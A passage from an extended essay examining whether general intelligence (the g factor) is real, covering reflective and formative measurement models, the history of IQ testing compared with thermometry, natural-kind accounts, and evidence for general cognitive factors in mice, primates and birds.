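The reflective and formative models differ about what happens when psychologists change a set of tests. Suppose two people take three subtests:

| | Vocabulary | Shapes | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 12 | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| Tom | 9 | 9 | 11 | 29 |

Maya leads by one point. If the psychologist drops vocabulary, Tom leads by 20 to 18. In a formative model, both rankings are correct, because the totals are two different indices. In a reflective model, Maya and Tom each have some level of general ability, and at least one ranking is wrong about who has more.

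A reflective model also implies that adding suitable tests makes the measurement more precise without changing what it measures. If all the tests correlate with one another at 0.5 because of a single common cause, the correlation between the total of *n* equally weighted tests and that cause is

√(*n* / (*n* + 1)).

This gives 0.89 for four tests and 0.95 for ten. Dropping one of the four reduces it only to 0.87.

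This pattern does not show which model is right, because Thomson's pool of elements produces the same numbers. If each test draws on a random half of the pool, the total score on ten tests should correlate at about 0.95 with the sum of all the elements. Van der Maas and colleagues also accept that indices made from different subtests can correlate highly.

The models differ more over a test that does not correlate with the others, such as the Kenyan test of herbal medicines. In a reflective model, such a test provides little or no information about general ability, so psychologists who want to measure that ability should leave it out. In a formative model, they may include it if the knowledge matters for their purpose, but including it changes what the index means.

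### Differences between people and quantities within them

Even if a reflective model correctly describes a population, its factor need not exist as a quantity inside any one person. Suppose three pupils take a vocabulary test and a puzzle test every week. Ana averages 30 on each, Ben 20 and Carl 10. Practice time is limited, so Ana scores 32 on vocabulary and 28 on puzzles in weeks when she reads more, and the reverse in weeks when she does more puzzles. Ben's and Carl's scores shift in the same way. A psychologist who compares the pupils' averages will find a perfect positive correlation between the tests and a single factor, but one who follows Ana alone will find that her two scores always move in opposite directions.

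The factor correctly describes who is ahead of whom, but not anything that rises and falls within Ana. A steady level of general ability may still explain both of her averages, although comparing her with Ben and Carl cannot show that it does.

Borsboom and colleagues cite a simulation in which each imaginary person's scores varied over time according to a different number of factors, one for one person, two for another, and so on. A model with one or two factors still described the differences between people very well.

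They also imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, holds them in working memory, remembers how to add, tries several rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Psychologists can describe every step without mentioning general intelligence. Someone else might solve the problem differently, whereas the same physical process produces every reading on a thermometer.

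To connect differences between people with changes within one person, we would need to show that both have the same effect. This is true of height, since a person who puts on platform shoes can reach the same shelf as someone taller. Nobody has shown that it is true of general intelligence.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that a person's position on the general factor cannot cause that person's answers, because the standard model treats the position as constant and a cause has to vary. This seems too strong. A car's engine stays the same size from one journey to the next, but its size still affects how fast the car can go, as a mechanic could show by fitting a larger one. A fixed general ability could affect a person's answers in the same way. But psychologists cannot swap one level of general ability for another in the same person, so they cannot tell whether the factor is a fixed quantity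 within each person or a pattern that appears only when people are compared.

### How the tests and the concept developed together

The early test designers had no agreed definition of intelligence. As Akbay recounts, Alfred Binet had to identify Paris schoolchildren who needed special classes. He and Théodore Simon thought of intelligence as the faculty of judgement. They tried out varied questions, compared the results with teachers' assessments and changed the questions that did badly. By 1911 they had removed some subtests because they were redundant or depended on learned information. They had also begun to use the test, which was designed as a diagnostic tool, to rank ordinary children.

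Lewis Terman adapted the test for American children and published the Stanford–Binet in 1916. He chose questions so that the average child of each age would score 100. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, and Terman concluded that intelligence varies continuously. By 1937, he and Maud Merrill recognised a problem, which they compared to lifting oneself over a fence by one's bootstraps. They had to assume that intelligence follows a bell curve to give the scale equal units, but they would have needed equal units to check that assumption.

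David Wechsler found a different fault in the Stanford–Binet score, which was mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. The spread of these scores shrank as children grew older, so a child who remained two standard deviations below average would score 76 at age 6, 81 at 10 and 84 at 14, without rising in rank. Wechsler therefore based IQ on how far a person's score is from the average for their age group. In 1941 he described intelligence itself as a kind of biological energy, but by 1958 he regarded energy as only a metaphor.

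All three men judged their tests partly by teachers' opinions, success at school or agreement with earlier tests. Wechsler objected that it was odd to check Binet's test against school progress, since Binet had designed it to improve on teachers' judgements, but he then used much the same checks himself. Akbay calls this process "degenerate bootstrapping", because psychologists refined their definitions, tests and theories by comparing them with one another and never anchored them in anything independent.

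Checking tests against other judgments of intelligence is circular, but it can still correct errors. Teachers may be right often enough to expose a useless test, and a good test may then show that a teacher has underestimated a quiet child. Wechsler's revision also corrected a real inconsistency. But if teachers, examinations and IQ tests share a bias, such as favouring pupils who are good with words, they can agree with one another and all give a distorted picture of intelligence. Repeating the comparison with more pupils will not reveal the mistake.

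Akbay thinks that brain research could end the circularity if researchers stopped treating *g* as the standard for judging their results. In an early study, people with high IQ scores showed less brain activity while solving reasoning puzzles. A later study found they showed more activity in the relevant networks when the task was harder. Such results might lead psychologists to revise their idea of intelligence, but not if they only look for the brain measure that correlates best with existing tests.

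### The comparison with temperature

Thermometry began with a similar circle. The philosopher Hasok Chang, whose work Akbay uses as a contrast, describes how scientists used their instruments and their concept of temperature to correct each other, without a secure foundation at the start. In early thermoscopes, trapped air expanded and moved a column of liquid that was open to the atmosphere, so the level depended on air pressure as well as temperature. Once people understood air pressure, they could remove its influence by sealing the tube.

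Thermometers also changed what people meant by heat and temperature. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, which helped scientists separate the two concepts.

Temperature and intelligence are comparable in the early stages of their measurement. People first judged temperature by touch, as teachers judged intelligence by impression, and instruments had to agree roughly with those judgements before anyone would trust them. Later, thermometers could correct the judgements, for example by showing that a cellar that feels warm in winter and cool in summer stays at nearly the same temperature all year. An IQ test can likewise contradict a teacher, so its initial dependence on teachers' opinions does not by itself discredit it.

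Intelligence still has no unit comparable to a degree of temperature. Lippmann (1922) warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that numerical scores make an intelligence test look like a foot rule, although people know how to isolate length in anything from soldiers to bricks and have not done the same for intelligence. IQ points are assigned by rank. Suppose the people at the 50th, 84th and 98th percentiles get 20, 30 and 40 marks on one test, and 20, 38 and 40 on another. Both tests will give them IQs of about 100, 115 and 130. The 15-point steps are equal because of the scoring rule, so they do not show that the steps in ability are equal.

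Unlike a temperature, an IQ also depends on how other people perform. If everyone else's performance improves and psychologists update the scale, a person who gives the same answers as before will get a lower IQ.

Temperature also has a theory that fixes its scale. Liquids expand unevenly, and a thermometer filled with water would actually fall as it warmed from 0 to 4 °C. Thermodynamics provides a scale that does not depend on any particular liquid. The greatest possible efficiency of an engine working between a hot body and a cold one depends only on the ratio of their absolute temperatures. For boiling water and melting ice it is

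1 − 273/373 = 0.27.

Temperature can be measured even though combining two cups of tea at 40 °C does not make a pot at 80 °C. Psychologists therefore don't need to show that units of intelligence can be added together like lengths, but they do need a theory that gives test scores a meaning beyond rank.

With such a theory, they could also tell when a test result is misleading. *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* (Fix, 2021) gives the example of a bathroom scale in an accelerating lift. We can use Newton's laws to calculate the error: if the lift accelerates upwards at a tenth of the strength of gravity, a 70 kg person will appear to weigh 77 kg. No theory of intelligence lets us calculate how many IQ points a person gains from patience. The lack of such a theory does not prove Fix's conclusion that general intelligence does not exist. Temperature was real even though people measured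 it for more than two centuries before Lord Kelvin proposed an absolute scale in 1848.

Psychologists have made at least one revision that resembles Black's distinction between heat and temperature, by separating fluid reasoning from crystallised knowledge. But Black's successors could measure heat and temperature in separate units, while psychologists still score both kinds of ability by comparing people with one another.

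## Whether the g factor meets the criteria for a natural kind

A grouping can be a natural kind without a unit of measurement. Biologists have no unit for being a tiger, yet tigers are a standard example of a natural kind. Serpico concluded that psychologists don't need to treat general intelligence as a natural kind.

He criticises the view, common in psychometrics and behavioural genetics, that intelligence is a single, highly heritable ability that everyone has to some degree.

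### Hidden essences

Serpico finds two forms of essentialism behind this picture. The philosopher Paul Griffiths uses "folk essentialism" for the pre-scientific belief that members of a species share an inner nature that explains their resemblance. Serpico thinks researchers make a similar assumption when they treat genes and environment as separate causes whose effects simply add up, because genes can then serve as the inner nature.

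An inherited disorder called phenylketonuria shows why the effects of genes and environment do not always add together. People who have it cannot properly process phenylalanine, a substance in many foods. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up and disrupts brain development, but a special diet can prevent this. The harm requires both the genetic variant and the ordinary diet, so nobody can say how many of the lost IQ points are due to each.

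The other form is the traditional belief in essences. Disability caused by phenylketonuria comes close to having one, since everyone with the condition shares a particular genetic fault. Serpico argues that such cases encouraged geneticists to look for individual genes that matter for intelligence in general, but he cites a 2012 study that judged most reported links between single genes and general intelligence to be probable false positives. Low IQ usually has a mixture of causes, such as birth complications, poor nutrition and head injuries, none of which is necessary.

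The charge of folk essentialism seems too broad. Geneticists also add up genetic and environmental effects when they study height, without concluding that tall people share an inner nature. A theory in which many genes each have a tiny effect is also very different from one based on a single essence. But Serpico is right that nobody has found a property that could be the essence of intelligence.

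### Quantities and kinds

General intelligence may not be the sort of thing that can be a natural kind. Serpico takes this objection from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who holds that kinds are categories, whereas traits that people have to varying degrees are dimensions. For example, low mood comes in degrees, and psychiatrists ask whether depression, rather than low mood, is a natural kind. Similarly, low IQ is one of several criteria for diagnosing intellectual disability.

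Physicists make the same distinction. Electrons are a kind, while mass is a property that things have in different amounts, but mass is just as real. A better question may therefore be whether general intelligence is a natural property, meaning one that gives the same causal powers to everything that has it to the same degree. In any case, the objection that general intelligence is a property rather than a kind has little force against Richard Boyd's account. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, writes of "kinds (properties, relations, etc.)", so he evidently meant the account to cover properties too.

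Not every property is natural. In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf gives the example of being "headsup", a property that everything in the universe has if his coin lands heads and nothing has otherwise. Having it makes no difference to anything. An IQ of 110 is a little like being headsup, because it depends partly on other people's scores, though it might still reflect a quantity inside the person.

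A natural quantity would have to work as mass does. A kilogram of lead and a kilogram of feathers need the same force to accelerate at the same rate, even though they are made of different materials. But two people with the same average test score can perform differently on a new test. Suppose Nadia scores 130 for memory and 100 each for reasoning and language, while Ruth scores 130 for language and 100 for the other two. Both average 110, but if a new test depends 80% on memory and 10% on each of the others, Nadia will score 124 and Ruth 103.

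A realist can reply that specific abilities also affect the result, just as air resistance makes feathers fall more slowly than lead. This is fair, but the realist still has to show that Nadia and Ruth share something besides a calculated average.

The g factor also fits the definition of a kind poorly because it describes how people differ, whereas a kind groups things by what they share. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no correlations between abilities and therefore no g factor, but people could still learn and reason. A complete explanation of the g factor might therefore leave out most of what makes human beings intelligent.

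### Intelligence as a property cluster

Because an essentialist account fails, Serpico tries to rebuild the standard picture as a homeostatic property cluster. The properties include performance on the subtests, the cognitive processes people use to solve them, and perhaps some features of genes and brains. In this version, the IQ score represents the cluster, *g* is the mechanism that causes the properties to occur together, and intelligence is the kind, to which all human beings belong. People with low, average and very high scores differ in how well this one mechanism works. Since *g* is a statistic and cannot cause anything, the mechanism would have to be an underlying general ability.

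Two people with the same low score may have quite different strengths and weaknesses, with different causes. An essentialist has trouble with such variety, but the cluster account allows it because members of a cluster need not share every property. Serpico therefore first presents this variety as a reason to prefer the cluster account.

Serpico then argues against calling general intelligence a natural kind because nobody has shown that the mechanism exists. If there is no general ability, psychologists have merely grouped the properties together. The variety of routes then counts against a single kind, since Serpico sees no point in treating many cognitive abilities as one thing when nothing unites them. He recommends studying the separate processes, some of which may turn out to be kinds.

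Dividing intelligence into components, as Serpico advises, is not guaranteed to yield natural kinds. Khalidi observes that the psychological categories most open to doubt are those that critics say lump several kinds together, which supports Serpico's advice. But he also mentions a philosopher who has challenged whether working memory, one of the likeliest candidates, is a natural kind.

### Escape from predators

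Serpico compares looking for genes that act on general intelligence with looking for genes for the speed at which animals escape predators. Researchers can measure which animals are faster, but they would do better to look for genes that affect the traits that speed depends on.

A runner's speed is its stride length multiplied by its strides per second. Suppose one gazelle takes 7-metre strides 3.2 times a second, and another takes 6.4-metre strides 3.5 times a second. Both run at 22.4 metres per second, or about 80 km/h. A biologist who knew only their speed would not know which muscles or bones to study.

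The comparison gives good reason not to expect a single mechanism, but it does not show that general intelligence is unreal. A gazelle's speed is a real property that helps determine whether a cheetah catches the animal, and natural selection can favour speed however the gazelle achieves it. The case for speed being real is stronger than the case for *g*, because a biologist can time one gazelle without comparing it to others.

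The study of seven tests showed that cognitive tests share much of their genetic variance. Geneticists who followed the advice to examine each component separately could miss this overlap.

### A network instead of a single mechanism

Serpico's cluster has one mechanism inside each person, but Boyd writes of "mechanisms" in the plural and leaves researchers to discover which ones count. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) points out that Boyd also allows these mechanisms to lie outside the things they hold together. Failing to find a single general ability therefore does not rule out a natural kind.

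Mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow, is a possible causal explanation for why abilities go together. In the simulation by van der Maas and colleagues, each of sixteen abilities ends at its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the other fifteen. If every limit is 3, every ability ends at 12, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. If one person's limit for memory is 5 instead, memory ends at about 14.3 and each of the other abilities at about 12.4. A higher limit for one ability slightly raises all the others, so the abilities correlate across people.

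The network does much less to keep a person's abilities at similar levels. Memory's limit was 2 points higher than the other abilities' limits, and memory is still 1.9 points ahead of them. In Boyd's biological examples, by contrast, unusual individuals tend to disappear. Boyd accepts imperfect homeostasis, so the network probably qualifies, but only loosely.

If it does, calling general intelligence a natural kind still means that someone's vocabulary helps predict their reasoning, and that the prediction works because of how minds develop. But it no longer means that people have different amounts of one ability.

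The other theories of the positive manifold fit Boyd's account less well. In Thomson's theory, the elements that tests share are independent, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. The test scores cluster even though the elements do not. The same is true of process overlap theory if executive processes vary independently.

Schools might be an external mechanism. Children who spend longer at school practise reading, arithmetic and abstract problems together, which could make these skills correlate. General intelligence would then be partly a product of society, but on Boyd's account it could still be a natural kind. He argues that social practices and theories can change the world only through ordinary causes, and that kinds that depend on such practices and theories can support explanations like any others.

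On Boyd's account, low scorers could form a kind even if one had a head injury and another was malnourished, as long as their minds now worked in the same way. Onishi and Serpico give the example of HIV, which people catch in different ways but which produces the same illness through one mechanism. Craver describes the usual rule that if researchers find two mechanisms underlying one disorder, they should divide it into two.

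Whether two mechanisms are the same depends on how much detail a researcher includes. If the description is detailed enough, no two brains work alike and everyone would be a separate kind, while a description as general as "abilities that support one another" may fit all human minds. Onishi and Serpico conclude that any satisfactory account of kinds will depend partly on researchers' interests. This makes Serpico's earlier verdict less decisive, since it relied on a contrast between kinds in nature and groupings that people make for their own purposes, but it does not show that a general ability exists.

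Onishi and Serpico also examine Khalidi's proposal that kinds are highly connected points in causal networks. A single ability that affected performance on every test would be an excellent example. In a mutualist network, though, the best-connected points would be particular abilities, so they would be better candidates for kinds than general intelligence.

### Prediction without a mechanism

Magnus (2014) argues in *NK≠HPC* that something can be a natural kind without being a homeostatic property cluster, or such a cluster without being a natural kind. If so, g could fail Boyd's test and still be a natural kind. Matthew Slater's account requires only that properties stay together reliably. He compares them to a clique of five friends. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there.

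A calculation shows how well mental abilities meet this standard. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The chance that a person is above average on all of *n* tests is then

1 / (*n* + 1).

The scores behave as if each were the sum of one shared number and one separate number, all equally variable. A person is above average on every test if the shared number, with its sign reversed, is lower than all *n* separate numbers. These *n* + 1 numbers are independent and equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability of being above average on every test is 1/(*n* + 1).

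The chance of being above average on every test is therefore 1/4 for three tests and 1/5 for four. Someone who is above average on three tests has a chance of 1/5 ÷ 1/4, or 80%, of being above average on a fourth, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated. Their chance of being above average on all seven remaining tests in a set of ten is 1/11 ÷ 1/4, or about 36%, compared with less than 1% for unrelated tests. So a few abilities predict the next one well but the whole set poorly. Slater wants some of the properties to indicate the whole cluster, at least imperfectly, and general intelligence meets that condition only moderately.

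The g factor's success in predicting outcomes in education and work also supports its status as a natural kind on this account. Serpico, in the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence* (2025), reports the objection that designers built IQ tests to predict academic success, so it is partly unsurprising that they do. This objection weakens the evidence from schools more than the evidence from correlations between very different tests.

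The larger problem is that this standard is easy to meet. Weiskopf mentions the philosopher Ruth Millikan's suggestion that even Californians might be a rough sort of kind if the criteria are loose enough. People with high credit scores might also qualify, because credit scores predict whether people repay loans. General intelligence could therefore meet the standard and still be only a useful index.

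Onishi and Serpico also object that stability alone gives no reason to expect members of a kind to share newly discovered properties. Biologists found that a young planthopper, an insect, has tiny gears on its hind legs that synchronise them as it jumps. They could reasonably expect other young planthoppers to have the gears too, because such a complex structure is unlikely to be an accident, but that reasoning relies on a cause behind the gears.

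Psychologists who invent a new mental test have reason to expect it to correlate with the old ones, because so many earlier tests have. But without a mechanism that explains these correlations, they cannot predict which tests will break the pattern. They had to test people in Kenya to learn that knowledge of herbal medicine did not correlate with abstract reasoning there.

### Functional kinds

A functional kind is defined by what its members do, so they can work in different ways and consist of different materials. A corkscrew, for example, is anything that can pull corks, whether it has two levers or one. General intelligence could therefore be a functional kind even though people reach high scores in different ways.

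The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro doubts that such groupings can be kinds. He argues that if two devices do the job in importantly different ways, they belong to different kinds, and if they do it in the same way, there is only one mechanism. Weiskopf answers with examples from biology. Horseshoe crabs and mammals both have eyes in which active cells dampen the signals of their neighbours, which sharpens edges. Their eyes use different cells, wiring and chemicals, and engineers have built silicon circuits that do the same thing. On the standard explanation, this dampening also makes both crabs and mammals see illusory light and dark bands at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. The shared function thus explains a further similarity that is not part of its definition.

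Another example is a group of three nerve cells that controls the rhythm of a lobster's stomach. In computer simulations, more than 450,000 versions of this network produced a suitable rhythm. In a separate experiment, researchers replaced one of the living cells with an electronic one and got the same overall pattern.

Weiskopf argues that a functional grouping is a kind if it is a recurring component of successful models of how creatures do things. Its claim to be a kind is stronger when it is more important in those models and when they apply more widely. A short-term memory store qualifies because it helps explain many abilities in people, animals and computers, even though few general statements may be true of all such stores.

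The g factor does badly by this standard. As the example of Einstein's number series showed, a model of how someone solves a problem may need no component called general intelligence. Serpico notes that *g* has never been prominent in cognitive science. General intelligence seems to be something that models of the mind have to explain rather than a component they use to explain how the mind works. According to Serpico's encyclopedia entry, many cognitive psychologists now regard it as a property of the mind as a whole.

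A capacity of a whole system might still be a functional kind in a broader sense than Weiskopf's. Eyes, for example, are defined as organs for seeing, but they also have other features in common. If all systems that can solve a wide range of problems also shared features that do not follow from that definition, general intelligence would have a good claim to being a functional kind. The neuroscientist John Duncan thinks that people solve complex problems by dividing them into simpler ones and combining the results. This may be one such shared feature, because perhaps any system with limited memory has to work this way, whatever it is made of.

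Godman (2015) argues in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* that scientists value kinds because their members share many properties, but that there is less reason to expect this the more the members' materials and mechanisms vary. She proposes that a shared history can explain the similarity, as when people copy a religion or an ideology from one another. Intelligent systems with separate histories would need another reason to be alike, such as the demands of the problems they solve. Researchers can only find out whether they are alike by comparing very different systems.

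The verdicts under the main accounts are:

| Account of kinds | Verdict on *g* |
|---|---|
| Shared essence | No; nobody has found one |
| Property cluster with a single general ability as its mechanism | Unproven; nobody has identified the ability |
| Property cluster with several mechanisms, internal or external | Yes, loosely, if mutualism is right |
| Highly connected point in a causal network | Only if a single general ability exists; otherwise its components are better candidates |
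| Stable cluster that supports prediction | Yes, to a moderate degree, for the kinds of people and tests already studied |
| Functional kind | No for the g factor; undecided for general intelligence as a capacity of whole systems |

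## Evidence from other animals

If schooling were the only source of the positive manifold, other animals would not show it. A general factor in mice or monkeys would therefore show that it has another source, although people would still have designed the tasks.

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the research on general intelligence in other animals, and was published with comments from dozens of other scientists. It separates differences between individuals of one species from differences between species. Mice that learn one task quickly may also learn others quickly, which would produce a general factor like the one in human test scores. Chimpanzees may also do better than lemurs at nearly everything, which would produce a general factor across species. That could happen even if a chimpanzee's score on one task did not help predict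 how it would compare with other chimpanzees on the next.

### Learning in mice

Louis Matzel and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2003. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes how they gave 56 mice five learning tasks with different sensory and physical demands, such as telling smells apart, learning to avoid something unpleasant and finding their way around. They used a genetically varied strain so that the mice would differ as much as possible. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the differences in their performance.

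If this factor is a principal component, the average correlation among the five tasks was at most

(5 × 0.38 − 1) / 4 ≈ 0.23,

which is almost the same as the average of 0.232 among the seven tests that adults took in the genetic study described earlier.

Chance probably contributed to the 38%. Unrelated tasks rarely correlate at exactly zero in a small sample, and the first component captures whatever pattern the accidental correlations form. With 56 mice and five unrelated tasks, it would typically account for nearly 30% of the variance, instead of the 20% expected in a very large sample. But a later study of 241 mice also found 38%, which chance cannot easily explain.

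Not every group of mice has shown a general factor. Charles Locurto and colleagues found none in 60 mice in 2003. In 2006 they found a general factor in two other groups, but only after they removed the control measures from the analysis, and it was stronger with a revised set of tasks. Whether a general factor appears therefore depends partly on which tasks and measures the researchers include.

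Matzel's group tested whether good learners were simply calmer or fitter than other mice by taking 21 further measures of 43 mice, including running speed, balance and reactions to stress. General activity, physical ability and direct measures of fear did not explain the factor. Mice that explored more tended to learn better, but drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning. To try to even out stress before testing, experimenters in *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands* held each of 98 mice for 90 seconds a day, five days a week, for two weeks.

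The factor seems to extend beyond simple learning. In a group of 26 mice, those with higher scores were better at working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item meant. Training mice's working memory raised their general scores, mainly by improving selective attention. As in humans, the factor was most closely related to selective attention, less closely to memory span, and only weakly to how long an animal could remember something.

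Kovacs and Conway, who attribute the g factor to shared processes for controlling attention, would expect this pattern, but so would someone who believes in a single general ability. The mice are strong evidence that a positive manifold can arise without schools, but they do not establish what causes it. A similar percentage also does not mean that a mouse is as versatile as a human. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the g factor does not measure how general any one agent is.

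### Monkeys, chimpanzees, dogs and birds

Most studies of other animals have been smaller. The table gives four results that Burkart and colleagues list. Beside each percentage is the highest average correlation it allows, if the percentage comes from a principal component.

| Animals | Number | Tasks | Share of variance | Highest possible average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | 0.38 |
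| Bowerbirds | 21 | 6 | 27.5% | 0.13 |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | 0.21 |
| Bowerbirds (another study) | 11 | 6 | 44% | 0.33 |

In samples of 11 to 21 animals, the first component of six unrelated tasks would explain roughly 30 to 40% of the variance by chance alone. The percentages for birds are therefore very weak evidence of a general factor, but the macaques' 48% is well above what chance would usually produce in a group of 30.

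The individual correlations are often weak as well. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* notes that in three earlier studies, each with 15 correlations, 8, 6 and 12 were below 0.25. The pheasants in its own study performed rather inconsistently even on similar tasks. A single task may therefore be a poor measure of a bird's ability. If so, the true correlations could be higher, as Spearman argued about his schoolchildren.

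Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) argue in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* that incorrectly reducing many scores to one factor can mislead researchers. They recommend statistical models that keep the traits separate. In a case study with data on how the animals were related, such a model revealed genetic associations that a single factor would have hidden.

Some researchers have found general factors with other methods or in other species. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, and found a general factor but no separate factors for particular kinds of ability. In 68 border collies, a general factor accounted for 17% of the variation. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*,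 looked for a general factor in pigeons, whose brains scientists already know well. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* also reports a common factor in dogs, but calls it only a statistical construct until further research validates it.

Studies conflict on whether chimpanzees have a general factor. Esther Herrmann and colleagues analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks, some about objects and some about other individuals. They found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, but no general factor in either. Since the method missed a general factor in humans too, its failure to find one in chimpanzees is weak evidence that they lack one. William Hopkins and colleagues later gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor, with a heritability of 53%. It was still there when they retested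 86 of the animals two years later. When they rotated the axes, the general factor seemed to disappear, just as it had for Thurstone.

Burkart and colleagues suggest that a general factor might also fail to show up because animals with a good general ability to learn may use it to become specialists. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. A test of tool use would then measure upbringing as well as ability. The Kenyan children who knew most about herbal medicines may have specialised in much the same way. But if specialisation can be used to explain away every negative result, no result will count against general intelligence. Burkart and colleagues therefore recommend testing animals with similar upbringings on elementary tasks, such as telling quantities apart or reversing a learned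 choice.

### Comparisons between species

Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined experiments on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera, using nine kinds of task. In one kind, an animal learns which of two objects hides food, and then the experimenter switches them. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. Great apes ranked above all the other primates, and the factor correlated with brain size.

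Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) counted published reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: invention, learning from others, tool use, extracting hidden food and deception. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance, and it correlated with the factor that Deaner's group found in experiments. This agreement is impressive because the two methods have different weaknesses.

Counting reports can still mislead. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that 96% of the cases of tool use in an earlier collection by Reader and Laland came from three genera: chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys. The imbalance remained after a correction for how much researchers study each group, so a few exceptional animals may strongly influence the correlations. In a comment on the review, Ludwig Huber adds that frequent tool use is a poor guide to ability.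 Experiments have not clearly shown that New Caledonian crows, which use tools, are cleverer than carrion crows, which do not.

Researchers who gave the same tasks to several species have found less support for a single scale. *A Modular Mind?* reanalyzed data from 99 apes and monkeys of seven species on 17 tasks and found no general factor within or between species. Herrmann's group found that young children and chimpanzees did equally well on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social tasks. Which of them is more intelligent overall depends partly on how many social tasks the test contains.

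Burkart and colleagues reply that these species are too close in general ability for the factor to stand out against specialised skills and random error. This is plausible, but then the factor may separate apes from lemurs without showing whether a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a gorilla.

A test can also suit one species better than another. In the Morris water maze, an animal has to swim to a hidden platform and remember where it is. *Rodent models in neuroscience research* reports that mice have more trouble with this than rats, but the difference disappeared in a dry maze. Wild rats often live near water and swim a lot, whereas mice avoid it. Motivation can also create differences in performance within a species. Among marmosets and their relatives, females have outperformed males at solving problems, but the difference disappeared when researchers accounted for whether the males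 were paying attention.

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that differences in perception, movement and motivation might explain all the apparent differences in intelligence between nonhuman species. Burkart and colleagues answer that these factors affect the results of some tasks less than others. For instance, when an experimenter switches which object is rewarded, every animal has already learned the first rule, so it must be able to see the objects and want the food. Locurto objects that researchers would need to repeat such tests with sights, smells and textures before ruling out Macphail's explanation, and doubts that anyone will do so much work.

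### Mutations as a common cause

Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch predict that most species will have a general factor whether or not they have a general ability. Random changes to a complex system usually damage it, so a mutation that affects several mental abilities will tend to make them all worse, even if each ability has its own brain system. Animals with many such mutations will do badly on many tasks. Similarly, neglected cars tend to have both bad brakes and weak headlights, although the two work separately.

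Ruben Arslan and colleagues point out that this would also help explain why intelligence correlates with health and height in humans. They suggest measuring health and size alongside mental abilities, and comparing strains of animals with different numbers of mutations.

In the existing mouse data, running speed, balance and similar measures had only weak and inconsistent links to the factor, which counts somewhat against the idea that it reflects overall bodily condition. Mutations that mainly affect the brain could still be responsible. The factor would then have a real common cause, but that cause would be damage rather than an ability the animals use to solve problems. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) also warn against inferring how minds work from a statistical pattern, in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*.

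Mutations that vary between individuals cannot explain why some species outperform others. Burkart and colleagues favour general intelligence as the explanation. They argue that no stable factor should appear across species if each had evolved its own set of separate skills. They also found that Deaner's factor shared about 66% of its variance with an independent measure of self-control in 11 kinds of primate. Arden and Zietsch reply that a larger brain, or better insulation of its nerve fibres, could improve many separate abilities at once.

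Locurto mainly objects that human test scores predict success outside the tests, while animal scores rarely have. In the study of 21 bowerbirds, males with higher general scores mated more successfully, but the study of 11 found no such link. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* is more encouraging, though particular abilities could be linked to survival without there being a general ability.

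### Similar abilities in different brains

Mice and humans inherited much of their brain structure from a common ancestor, so a resemblance between them may have evolved only once. Birds provide a better test. Matzel and Bruno Sauce describe a region of the bird brain that performs many of the functions of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. The bird region is at the opposite end of the forebrain, lacks the cortex's six layers and has a different pattern of gene activity. Yet both regions combine information from several senses, depend on dopamine and support working memory. Matzel and Sauce think that the two regions may have become alike over about 300 million years, and that general intelligence may have evolved more than once.

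Some birds also behave much like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* compares the two groups on both kinds of task. Irene Pepperberg taught a parrot to say "none" when two objects had nothing in common or did not differ. Without further training, the parrot then used the word when two objects were the same size and when a collection contained no objects of the kind it was asked about. Burkart and colleagues regard such transfer between domains as especially good evidence of general intelligence.

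Octopuses are much more distantly related to us. Kay Holekamp and Risto Miikkulainen report that octopuses use tools, play and recognise individual humans, although most live alone and die young. This is hard to explain with Burkart and colleagues' own theory, which says that large brains evolved because learning from others made them worth the energy they use. Holekamp and Miikkulainen think unpredictable surroundings are a better explanation, because any animal that can change its behaviour has an advantage in them.

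If evolution has repeatedly produced flexible problem solvers with such different brains, environments may favour certain abilities whether or not people value them. That would support the idea that general intelligence is a functional kind, defined by what its members do.

A sceptic can reply that the similarity comes from the tasks we choose to compare. Scientists look for tool use, planning and counting because humans are good at them. As Arden and Zietsch put it, "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat." In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) similarly argues that humans judge evolutionary success by technology and control of their surroundings. If they judged it by how long animals have existed, horseshoe crabs, at over 450 million years, would rank far above humans, at about 300,000 years. Klotz regards intelligence as an evaluation of behaviour in a situation, not a property of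 the animal itself.

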